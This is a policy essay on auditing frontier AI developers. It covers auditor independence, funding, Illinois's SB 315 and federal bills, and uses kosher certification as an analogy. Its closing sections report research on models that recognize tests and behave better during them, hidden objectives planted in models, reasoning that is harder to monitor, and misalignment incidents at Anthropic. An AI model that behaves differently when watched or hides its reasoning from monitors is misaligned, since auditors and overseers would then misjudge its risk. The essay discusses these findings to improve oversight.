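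These ties aren't equally worrying. Hedley's past job at OpenAI would be a conflict of interest if he assessed OpenAI. Dattani's link to Transluce doesn't connect him to any developer, but it would matter if Transluce had to check METR's work. Assessors who check each other's work need to be independent of one another as well as of the companies.

METR disclosed, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people he was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. The kosher industry is also close-knit, which Lytton counts in its favor. But kosher supervisors live among the people who eat the food, while AI assessors often live among employees of the companies they assess.

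Shares are a more direct problem, because many experts own stock in a developer where they used to work. If a critical audit cut the developer's value by 5 percent, an auditor with $1 million of its stock would lose $50,000. An auditor with $100,000 in an index fund that held 3 percent of its money in the developer would lose $150. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues would ban direct holdings only for lead auditors and have everyone else disclose theirs, because a complete ban might leave too few qualified people. Former employees of a private company may also be unable to sell their shares quickly.

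They propose several other safeguards:

- cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and developers;
- public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes;
- strict separation of auditing from consulting;
- standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor;
- a limit on how much revenue may come from one client, perhaps above the usual 10 or 15 percent because there are so few frontier developers.

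A long cooling-off period could be impractical in a field that had only a few hundred full-time specialists in January. If it would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues would let a recent employee work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. They acknowledge that the lead auditor could then lead in name only while the subcontractor does the real work. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings would help, because someone with no stake in the company would be accountable for them.

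*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating assessors so they don't grow too close to the people they assess. It also warns against giving the developer too much control over an assessor's notes and records. Such control could become a problem for METR's team at Anthropic, which uses the company's hardware. Keeping secrets on those machines makes sense for security, but the agreement should say who can read the assessors' drafts and messages.

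### Who else could pay?

Donations have allowed METR to avoid fees, but they may not pay for regular audits of every developer. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the companies pay into a common fund, on the grounds that philanthropic support is unpredictable and insufficient. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene the founding members and help provide the initial money. That could get a fund started quickly, but an industry body shouldn't also decide which assessors get the money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate institution to accredit and fund assessors.

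Brundage and colleagues list the main alternatives to having the audited company pay. Insurers could pay, a regulator could run a pool, business customers in high-stakes industries could share the cost, or the whole industry could pay a levy. Several of these sources could also be combined. Brundage and colleagues find insurers and regulators particularly promising, because both should want an accurate picture of the risk more than a satisfied client.

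They decline to recommend any of them for now, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, and the Gujarat experiment is one of the few exceptions. This caution is reasonable, since each payer would care about different things. An insurer that covers up to $500 million of damage would pay for only 1 percent of a $50 billion accident, so it would have little financial reason to look for risks much larger than its limit. A hospital that uses a chatbot would want to know how often it makes medical errors, but might not pay to find out whether criminals could use the same model to design a virus.

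Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. By November, though, outside assessments still typically happened when a company volunteered for one or commissioned and paid for it. The most visible change that autumn was in the access assessors had rather than in how they were paid.

A new source of money wouldn't have changed METR's October review much, because Anthropic wasn't paying for it. METR would have gained more from a right to come back for later reviews, regardless of what it wrote. A donor can't provide that, but an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that shuts out its assessor, and a government could require access by law.

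## Illinois and other laws for private audits of AI developers

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. METR can assess Anthropic only with Anthropic's permission, but a developer covered by the Illinois law won't be able to end its audits by declining to renew an agreement. The developer will still choose and pay its auditor.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The vote was 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI backed the bill, according to The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion piece by two founders of an AI assurance company. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety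 Law*. California and New York already had laws on safety frameworks, but neither state requires an audit.

### Who needs an auditor, and by when

The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers." These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company's audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

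The act has no deadline for finishing an audit. The developer must publish the results within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, but an auditor hired in December 2028 could presumably deliver that report well into 2029. By then the developer may have replaced the models the auditor examined.

Some developers should have auditors sooner. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire one by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no date for completing the work. The companies have until the end of January to adopt minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so they may hire auditors a month before those standards are in place.

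### The auditor's fee and qualifications

Under the Illinois act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result. The fee rule, like the similar one in AEF-1, doesn't stop the developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year, and the developer doesn't have to explain why. The act also doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer.

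The act doesn't define "financial interest." Shares in the developer surely count, but it is less clear whether a consulting contract or free use of the developer's models does. An unpaid research partnership may involve no financial interest, so the Korea Times piece goes too far in claiming that the act forbids auditors with research relationships to the developer. The act deals with other ties through disclosure. The auditor's report must name everyone who worked on the audit and list any conflicts of interest they have, and the lead auditor must sign it.

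Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that these requirements will leave considerably fewer candidates at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may have no formal audit experience.

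No public body decides who is competent to audit AI developers. The founders complain in their op-ed that Illinois has no license, registry or disciplinary board for AI auditors. Their company would probably benefit if AI auditing became a recognized profession, but they are right about the gap. The act's penalties apply to developers, so an auditor who approves a dangerous company can't be fined under it or lose a license. The main financial deterrent is damage to her reputation, but clients choose their auditors, and some may not want one known for strictness.

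### What the auditor and the state may see

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require her to read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes or copies. These restrictions are understandable for documents that a foreign intelligence service would like to steal, but a second auditor can't easily check the first auditor's conclusions if the first auditor's files contain almost no evidence.

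The finished report goes to the developer, which may remove trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer then publishes the redacted report with a short summary and sends the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward.

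DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) observes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might get one, perhaps during a lawsuit. But the attorney general would ordinarily see only the version redacted by the developer.

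A kosher agency's visiting inspector reports to his own headquarters, and the plant doesn't edit his findings first. Illinois could get closer to this by requiring the auditor to send her full report to the attorney general on the day she gives it to the developer. The state already has to protect confidential safety reports, so protecting these audit reports would not be an entirely new responsibility.

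Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the act if it breaks its own safety framework, so an honest audit could give the attorney general a case against the company that paid for it. The fines are modest, since $3 million is about 0.6 percent of a year's revenue even for a developer that barely meets the revenue threshold.

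### A standard the developer partly writes

Illinois auditors will check compliance with only one section of the act, which covers safety frameworks, the reports a developer publishes with each new model, and the truth of its statements about catastrophic risk. The rules on reporting incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could apparently give a clean report to a company that had broken them. Some law firms' summaries nevertheless describe the audit as covering the whole act.

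The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, and how it protects the model from theft. The developer largely decides what to promise on each. Suppose one company promises to run 200 tests of whether a model will help with biological weapons before every release, but runs only 120. Another promises "appropriate testing" and runs 20. The auditor would probably have to report a deviation at the first company, even though it ran six times as many tests as the second.

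This is very different from kosher certification. Kosher contracts contain lists specific to each plant, but the agency approves those lists under a religious law that neither the agency nor the company wrote. If a yogurt maker could write its own kosher rules, it could allow pork gelatin, and the inspector would confirm only that it had followed its rules. Nobody outside the developer has to approve an Illinois framework, and the developer can weaken it as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

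Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate in September to have the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. The best argument for the Illinois approach is that nobody yet knows what the standards should be. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging that developers should publish frameworks, which at least lets outsiders compare them. Even an audit against a weak framework makes it harder for a company to break its promises quietly. But fining developers for broken promises and not for vague ones gives them a reason to promise less. A minimum standard for each of the ten subjects would weaken that incentive, even if it started fairly low.

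### The proposals for licensed verifiers

Other laws and bills would have the government license auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The largest proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes a new Under Secretary at the Commerce Department who would license and oversee IVOs. The largest developers would have to hire an IVO. Penalties in that version run up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost ten times the Illinois maximum for a repeat offense.

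A federal verifier's job would also be broader than an Illinois auditor's. In an earlier draft that Cybersecurity Dive reported on, verifiers had to confirm that a developer followed its framework and judge whether the framework was adequate. They would report directly to the government. These duties would address two of the biggest weaknesses in the Illinois law.

Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on November 19. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised bill still relies on IVOs and would let the government block dangerous models, but it has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of the new version. Without binding standards, a lot would depend on what each verifier considers adequate, and a developer could look for a lenient one.

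The state plans offer developers protection in court. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI has republished, describes two of them. Connecticut's pilot, which became law this spring, lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have had the attorney general accredit private standard-setters. (Virginia has only ordered a study.)

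| Law or bill | Who licenses the auditor | Who chooses and pays | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | The developer | It meets a legal duty |
| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce Department official | The developer | It meets a legal duty |
| Connecticut pilot | The consumer-protection department | Typically the developer | Some help in court |
| California SB 813 (failed) | The attorney general | Typically the developer | A shield from tort liability |

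The last two rows differ in how much legal protection a certificate gives, which affects the kind of certificate developers want. Under SB 813, a developer that met the private standard would have been shielded from suits over torts, which are wrongs for which the victim can sue. It would have wanted the cheapest certificate that gave this protection, much as the Peanut Corporation's customers wanted a certificate for their files. In Connecticut, a certificate helps a developer but doesn't fully protect it. If judges and juries give more weight to a certificate from a strict verifier, developers have a reason to hire a strict one. This is closer to kosher certification, where food companies pay for the OU's symbol because shoppers trust it.

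A federal audit might also help developers meet Illinois's requirements, because the state can accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if that law requires audits at least as strict. A single verifier could then satisfy both governments, and it would at least hold a license that could be revoked.

### The case for competing verifiers

The bills draw on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's theory of "regulatory markets," in which the government sets a level of safety and licenses private regulators that compete to get developers to meet it. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators. The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed a version he calls "private governance," which he compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned his proposal into model legislation.

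They mainly argue that legislators know much less about frontier AI than the companies do, and that any testing method written into a statute will soon be out of date. A private verifier can hire specialists and change its tests in a week. Competition gives it a reason to find better tests, and the government can take away its license if it does bad work. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk," and leaving the methods to the verifiers.

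AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers, giving the verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. Competition among verifiers could make this worse because there are so few developers. If five verifiers each had one developer as their only client, a verifier would lose as much money by refusing to certify its client as by losing its license for a false certificate. By the earlier calculation, honesty would be profitable only if a false certificate were certain to be exposed.

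Licensing can keep verifiers honest only if the government finds out about bad work in time. Fathom wants verifiers to lose their licenses if their methods fail in practice. For common harms, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, a regulator could compare verifiers' records and drop the worst. For catastrophic risks, the first clear evidence that a verifier was wrong might be a catastrophe, so the regulator would need to check verifiers' work beforehand by repeating part of it or planting problems for them to find. The regulator might also hesitate to revoke a license if only two or three verifiers were available, as the OU hesitated to drop Agriprocessors.

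A better reply is that verifiers can compete without developers choosing among them. The regulator could license several verifiers and assign them to developers by lottery, with developers paying a levy. Verifiers could still compete to qualify, and to keep their licenses when the regulator checked their work. Since the objection is mostly about who picks the verifier, this would answer it while still using private expertise.

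Under a separate section of SB 315, Illinois already requires each large developer to pay the state's emergency management agency its share of the cost of administering the act. If legislators added the auditors' fees to that cost and let the agency assign the auditors, Illinois would have something like Gujarat's central pool. An emergency management agency may not be able to judge AI auditors, so it would need to hire people who can.

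*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) adds that truly independent verification also needs records made at the time of each decision. A lottery wouldn't help an auditor who arrived months after a risky decision and found that nobody had written down the reasons for it.

### Mandatory insurance

AI Frontiers would replace licensed verifiers with a requirement that developers carry liability insurance, so that whoever assessed the risk would have money at stake. If an insurer covers up to $1 billion of damage from a developer's models and thinks the chance of an accident that large is 1 percent a year, it expects to pay out $10 million a year. If the true chance is 2 percent, its expected cost is $20 million. An insurer that ignored a bad finding to please the developer would therefore lose an extra $10 million a year on average even if nobody found out,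 whereas a verifier that did the same would lose nothing until it was exposed.

Underwriters Laboratories is a good precedent for private audits. An insurance investigator founded it in Chicago in 1894, when electrical fires were burning down buildings. But fires were common enough for insurers to learn from them, and major AI accidents may not be. If the annual risk of such an accident were 2 percent, the chance of having none in ten years would be about 82 percent. If the risk were 1 percent, the chance would be about 90 percent. A decade without an accident would therefore hardly show which estimate was right, and the manager who sold the policy might have retired by then.

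Developers would also presumably choose their insurers. The lowest price may come from the insurer that has underestimated the risk the most or from the one that has studied it best, and the developer doesn't need to know which. An insurer that underestimated the risk will lose money if the accident happens, but only up to the limit of the policy and of its own capital. In Illinois, one test of a catastrophic risk is property damage of more than $1 billion, so a $1 billion policy would not cover all the damage from a catastrophe that met that test.

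A legislature could extend the insurance cover by making developers share the cost of very large accidents. Federal law requires all operators of American nuclear plants to contribute if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds its private insurance. Sharing these costs would give AI developers a reason to watch one another, as kosher agencies do when they accept ingredients certified by other agencies. It might also give developers an excuse to exchange information that competition law would normally discourage them from sharing, so a regulator would have to supervise the arrangement.

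Insurance also depends on liability, since an insurer has no reason to prevent harm that its client will never have to pay for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed federal framework, argues that liability for severe harms is what would give the framework's other obligations consequences, and that the hard part is turning this principle into a workable standard. Mandatory insurance and the kind of shield in SB 813 therefore work against each other. Insurance seems more promising as an addition to audits than as a replacement, because an insurer that relied on an auditor's report would have a strong interest in its accuracy.

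### Government evaluators

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three main bills in Congress. Models would have to meet government standards, the Commerce Secretary could block a release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, but IVOs would do the testing.

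There is a good case for having public evaluators do some of this work. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes from other industries. They recommended that public bodies take a direct part in the tests most critical to safety, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Their reasons were that the risks are severe, the information is sensitive and companies' claims are costly to verify. They thought a private market under public oversight could handle audits of governance and security, and tests that only require prompting the model.

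Their division makes sense. An evaluator testing whether a model can help design a virus may need to know how to design one, and a government can give her a security clearance and a secure laboratory. Checking whether a company followed its own approval process is more like ordinary auditing. Most of what Illinois requires is this kind of checking, so private auditors could do it while a federal office ran the most sensitive tests.

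The small number of developers is also a reason to have the government assess them. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with roughly five frontier labs, public assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. But it warns that a rule against releasing untested models is effective only to the extent that the testing agency can keep up. Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees. If each evaluator cost $300,000 a year, an invented figure, 200 of them would cost $60 million, or $12 million for each of five developers. The companies could easily pay that through a levy, but recruiting 200 evaluators would be harder because they could earn far more working for the companies.

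Inspectors paid by the government can still do poor work, as the federal meat inspectors at Postville did, and a government short of money may dismiss its inspectors, as New York did. Politicians who want a new model released quickly may also put pressure on government evaluators. The evaluators would work in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. A private auditor with a right to publish would be a useful check on these evaluators.

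Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, though the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would start in July 2028, six months after the Illinois audit duty begins.

Europe combines public oversight with outside testing. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks, in addition to the companies' own tests. The Illinois audit instead checks whether the company kept its promises.

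The European duty has two exceptions. A company may skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception makes sense because qualified evaluators are scarce, but it leaves the search to a company that might prefer to find nobody. The European AI Office could fix this by keeping its own list of qualified evaluators and asking the company why none of them was suitable.

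### Who would do the work of observant shoppers?

Kosher agencies have nearly a million strict customers who read labels and complain when something looks wrong. More people use AI than buy kosher food, but few AI users read safety frameworks. The law firm Akerman describes laws that only require transparency as a "buyer beware" approach because they leave the public and others to make their own judgments, but most chatbot users have no way to judge how well a developer guards against catastrophe.

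The law can partly make up for the public's limited knowledge by helping people who know more. In Illinois, employees responsible for dealing with serious safety risks may report dangers to the state, and the developer may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These employees are better placed to notice problems than someone shopping for kosher food, because they work inside the company. The state must also give the public a way to report serious incidents, somewhat like a kosher agency's hotline, but officials have to review only developers' reports.

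The act doesn't clearly protect whistleblowers on the auditor's own staff, and a developer may bind the auditor to confidentiality. A junior auditor who thought her boss had softened a finding might therefore have no safe way to tell the attorney general. Legislators could easily extend the whistleblower rules to her. The law also gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, so if the attorney general is busy or uninterested, a warning may be ignored.

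Insurers would be more persistent than the public but would look mainly for harms that could cost them money. For example, a court might never trace a stolen model to the developer that lost it, in which case the insurer would have no claim to pay. Insurers would probably do best on risks similar to those they already cover, such as cyberattacks.

Business customers may be the closest substitute. A bank or hospital that builds its services on a frontier model has technical staff, a contract and often a choice of suppliers. DLA Piper says it is unclear whether the published audit reports will affect the companies that build products on these models. If they do, developers could lose far more in sales than in fines. For example, if a developer earned $6 billion a year from businesses and customers who provide 5 percent of that left after a bad audit, it would lose $300 million, a hundred times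 the maximum Illinois penalty for a repeat violation.

These customers will care most about their own losses. A bank wants to know whether the model will leak its clients' data, and may not ask whether the same model helps terrorists. Observant shoppers, by contrast, look for exactly what the kosher symbol certifies. A bank might still insist on a clean audit of catastrophic risk if its regulator or insurer demanded one, or if a scandal at the developer would embarrass it. Government agencies could also demand one, since they buy AI and have a duty to the public.

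Business customers could also bring in their own auditors. An auditor who approves a hospital's diagnostic software has to rely on someone else's account of the underlying model, much as a kosher agency depends on vanilla certified by a rival. If she could lose her reputation over a flaw in that model, she would want to read more than a redacted report. Developers could let these auditors read the full report on site, under the same restrictions that Illinois lets them impose on the auditor who wrote it.

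## Coca-Cola's formula and AI models: what an inspector can check

Coca-Cola guarded its formula closely, but in the 1930s it let Tobias Geffen, an Orthodox rabbi in Atlanta, see what was in the drink on condition that he keep it secret. The company had its headquarters in Atlanta, and other rabbis had been asking Geffen since at least 1925 whether Jews could drink Coca-Cola.

It took Geffen years to get an answer. Mintz, in *Is Coca-Cola Kosher?*, quotes a 1932 letter from a Memphis congregation asking whether Geffen had obtained the drink's exact contents, which the company had been unwilling to give him. According to a Geffen family story, he told Harold Hirsch, Coca-Cola's lawyer and a prominent member of Atlanta's Jewish community, that without the formula he would have to declare the drink non-kosher. Six months later Hirsch got him access.

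Even then, according to the Jewish Virtual Library, the company told him the names of the ingredients but not their proportions. He must have learned at least one proportion, though, because his ruling depends on it.

### One part in a thousand

Geffen published the ruling in 1935. The English translation refers to the two problem ingredients only as "M" and "A", after Talmudic words for a pickle brine and a sauce. Hirsch had read a draft and asked him to remove "any reference to glycerine or alcohol as such." Readers could follow Geffen's legal reasoning, but they had to trust him about what was in the drink.

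"M" was glycerin, a syrupy liquid that helps spread flavor through a drink. Coca-Cola's glycerin came from the fat of non-kosher animals. It made up only one part in a thousand, and kosher law generally ignores a forbidden substance that makes up less than one part in sixty.

Geffen held that the limit didn't apply. Distillations' *The Real Thing* (2013) explains that the rule exists for accidents, such as a pat of butter falling into a beef stew, and Coca-Cola added the glycerin on purpose. Rabbis had long disagreed about deliberate traces, according to Ohr Somayach's *The Coca-Cola Kashrus Controversy*, so Geffen asked the company to change the drink to satisfy both sides. Coca-Cola agreed to use glycerin from vegetable oil, supplied by Procter & Gamble. For Passover, when Jews may not consume fermented grain, it replaced the grain alcohol ("A") with alcohol from beet or cane sugar.

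Another rabbi, Shmuel Pardes of Chicago, had seen the formula and approved the original drink. He wrote in 1931 that workers in Atlanta had revealed "all the secrets and even the secret formula." His journal was carrying Coca-Cola advertisements, which gave him a reason to be lenient, but he may also have asked the wrong question. He had relied partly on chemists, who couldn't have determined whether the drink's glycerin came from cottonseed or animal fat because the two are chemically identical.

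Geffen's own check also had a gap. In 1936 Coca-Cola sent him confidential affidavits that Procter & Gamble's glycerin was entirely vegetable, and they were true. In 1957 Rabbi Eliezer Silver visited the supplier's Cincinnati plant and found that animal and vegetable glycerin ran through the same pipes. Everyone had apparently been honest, but for about two decades nobody had asked about the pipes. Since equipment can pass on what it absorbs, Silver announced that Coca-Cola had not been kosher until then. Procter & Gamble spent $30,000 on separate pipes.

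### How agencies handle secret formulas today

Kosher agencies now routinely see trade secrets. The OU insists on knowing every ingredient, process and piece of equipment in a plant, and OU Kosher's *Confidentiality* states that every certification agreement includes a promise to keep this information secret.

Flavor companies are the hardest case, because a large one may make thousands of products and keeps its recipes and its suppliers' names secret. Rabbi Gavriel Price manages a couple of dozen of these accounts for the OU. He told Steven Genack, in *Rabbi Gavriel Price Demystifies the Kosher Flavor Industry*, that every company he had dealt with was comfortable with full disclosure. In return, the OU asks only questions that bear on its work. Zywica writes in *Getting the Flavor of Certifying Flavors* that the agency approves raw materials in advance and that its field representative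 can compare the formulas with the tanks in the plant.

The plant's list of approved ingredients also contains more than names, because a name such as "glycerin" is not enough, as Coca-Cola learned. OU Kosher's *Ingredients* (2015) explains that each entry gives the supplier, whether the ingredient is dairy or pareve, which kosher symbol it must carry, and any special conditions.

AI developers could share their secrets in much the same way, and some already do. An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, read documents on the company's premises and publish only her conclusions. Secrecy therefore need not prevent an audit, provided the company is willing to share its secrets or the law compels it to.

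### Why opacity is different

A model can also be opaque, meaning nobody, including its developer, can fully explain or predict its behavior by examining its internals. A confidentiality agreement doesn't help here, because the developer has no full explanation to share.

Kosher status depends on a product's history. Once Geffen knew which oil the glycerin came from, and Silver knew which pipes it went through, they could apply the law and reach a verdict. Rabbis might disagree about the law, but they didn't have to predict how the product would behave later. A model's safety depends on what it will do in situations that haven't happened yet, which an inspector can't determine just from knowing what went into it.

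After cybersecurity incidents involving Claude in 2026, Anthropic investigated and could not identify a single cause. Its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. Anthropic had trained the models itself and had more access to them than any outside auditor is likely to get.

### The ingredient list: training data and weights

The closest things a model has to an ingredient list are its training data and its weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds. An auditor with access to the data can check specific claims, such as that the developer removed papers on making viruses more dangerous. But she has no list of approved data that would make a model safe.

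An AI auditor also has no equivalent of the one-in-sixty rule. In 2025 researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. A small part of the training data can therefore have effects that are hard to predict from its size or subject.

Access to data and weights still helps a lot. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts as an ordinary customer would, failed. This is good evidence for giving auditors deep access, but the test was easier than a real audit. The researchers had planted the objective through documents that the teams could find in the training data, and a real model's bad behavior may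 have no such obvious source.

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model by examining its internal activity, and they can make a mistake like the chemists'. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got results that seemed to show it responding to human emotions. The paper points out that several popular interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An auditor should therefore test a method on such a network before trusting its explanation of a real model.

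Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

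Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These decisions don't prove that a full explanation is impossible, since Anthropic's team changed course partly because it urgently needed to investigate misbehavior in current models. But an audit system that begins in 2027 or 2028 shouldn't depend on anyone being able to read a model the way a rabbi reads a formula.

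Partial explanations can still be useful. A tool that translates a model's internal activity has helped automated auditors find out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved, even without access to its training data. If such a tool finds something suspicious, the auditor knows where to look, but she learns much less if it finds nothing.

### Watching production: training runs

Kosher agencies keep a supervisor on site when records wouldn't reveal a breach. Someone auditing an AI developer could also be on site during a training run, the process that sets a model's weights, and would catch some mistakes.

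Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Developers generally try not to grade this reasoning during training, because grading it could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good regardless of what the model is doing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the reasoning to Anthropic's grading system. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed the reasoning in a smaller part of Opus 4.6's training, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process then.

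This closely resembles the case of Procter & Gamble's pipes. In both cases, the company meant to keep two things apart, its equipment mixed them, and its assurances were wrong without anyone lying. An outside inspector could have traced where the reasoning went without understanding the model, and might have found the error sooner.

A kosher supervisor who sees a baker put oil, flour and sugar into a clean pan knows what kind of cake will come out. An auditor watching a training run sees scores rise while a computer makes tiny changes to billions of numbers, and she can't tell from this whether the model is becoming safe. She can confirm that the developer followed its recipe, but nobody knows a recipe that reliably produces a safe model.

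### The surprise visit: models that recognize tests

Unannounced kosher inspections work because the evidence exists whether or not the inspector comes. If a restaurant has boxes of non-kosher chicken in its freezer, the owner can't remove them when the inspector arrives. In a behavioral test of an AI model, the evidence is whatever the model does during the test. If the model detects that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would otherwise.

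Frontier models can often tell when they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), some of whom are researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, built *EvalDetectBench*, a benchmark that measures how well models distinguish tests from real use. It includes transcripts of tests that developers report when they release models. It also measures how easily models recognize each test, so an auditor could find out whether her own test is too obvious before she relies on it.

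*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model's output so often mentioned being tested. That decision was honest, but it depended on those mentions appearing in the output. The paper also reports a signal in the internal activity of each of six models that separated test prompts from real ones. Given one prompt of each kind, a simple detector using that signal would rank them correctly more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model could therefore contain information about being in a test that its output doesn't mention.

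A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 models whose weights anyone can download, treats recognition and behavior change as separate questions. It warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

Some evidence suggests that a model can behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, discusses Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model did almost nothing wrong in its misalignment tests, but it often recognized them as tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signals connected with that recognition, it misbehaved more often. Suppressing the signals might have affected the model in other ways too, so we can't tell from this result exactly how it would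 behave in real use.

An audit can greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves if the model can detect tests. Suppose a model misbehaves 2 percent of the time when it doesn't detect a test, and never when it does. If it detects 95 percent of tests, then 50 out of 1,000 will go undetected, and it will misbehave in about one of them. The auditor would report a rate of 0.1 percent, when the rate in real use could be twenty times higher. Running another 10,000 tests of the same kind would make the auditor more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

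Back-checks don't solve this, because a second team running the same tests will get the same reassuring result. It would be better to make tests look more like ordinary work and to examine records of what the model did for real users, while protecting their privacy. Anthropic's August risk report lists as one of its limitations that the company's models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

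### The lasting certificate: models that change after the audit

A kosher certificate can stay valid because the company may not add an ingredient without the agency's approval. An AI developer can change a model's instructions, safeguards or connected software without retraining it, and later replace the model, so an audit's verdict applies to a particular time. METR's verdict that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, for example, applied to July 2026.

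Monitoring methods that worked on old models can also work less well on new ones. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An auditor who approved a company's monitoring because its staff could read a model's reasoning would have to reassess that monitoring if the next model wrote out less of its reasoning.

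Suppose a developer makes one change a week, and each has a 2 percent chance of making an audit's main finding wrong. The chance that the finding still holds is about 59 percent after six months and about 35 percent after a year, when an Illinois developer would be due for its next audit.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire when they go out of date. Each certificate would name the model version and safety settings it covered, and a significant change would suspend or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change. Areas that change slowly, such as governance and security, would need a full review only once or twice a year.

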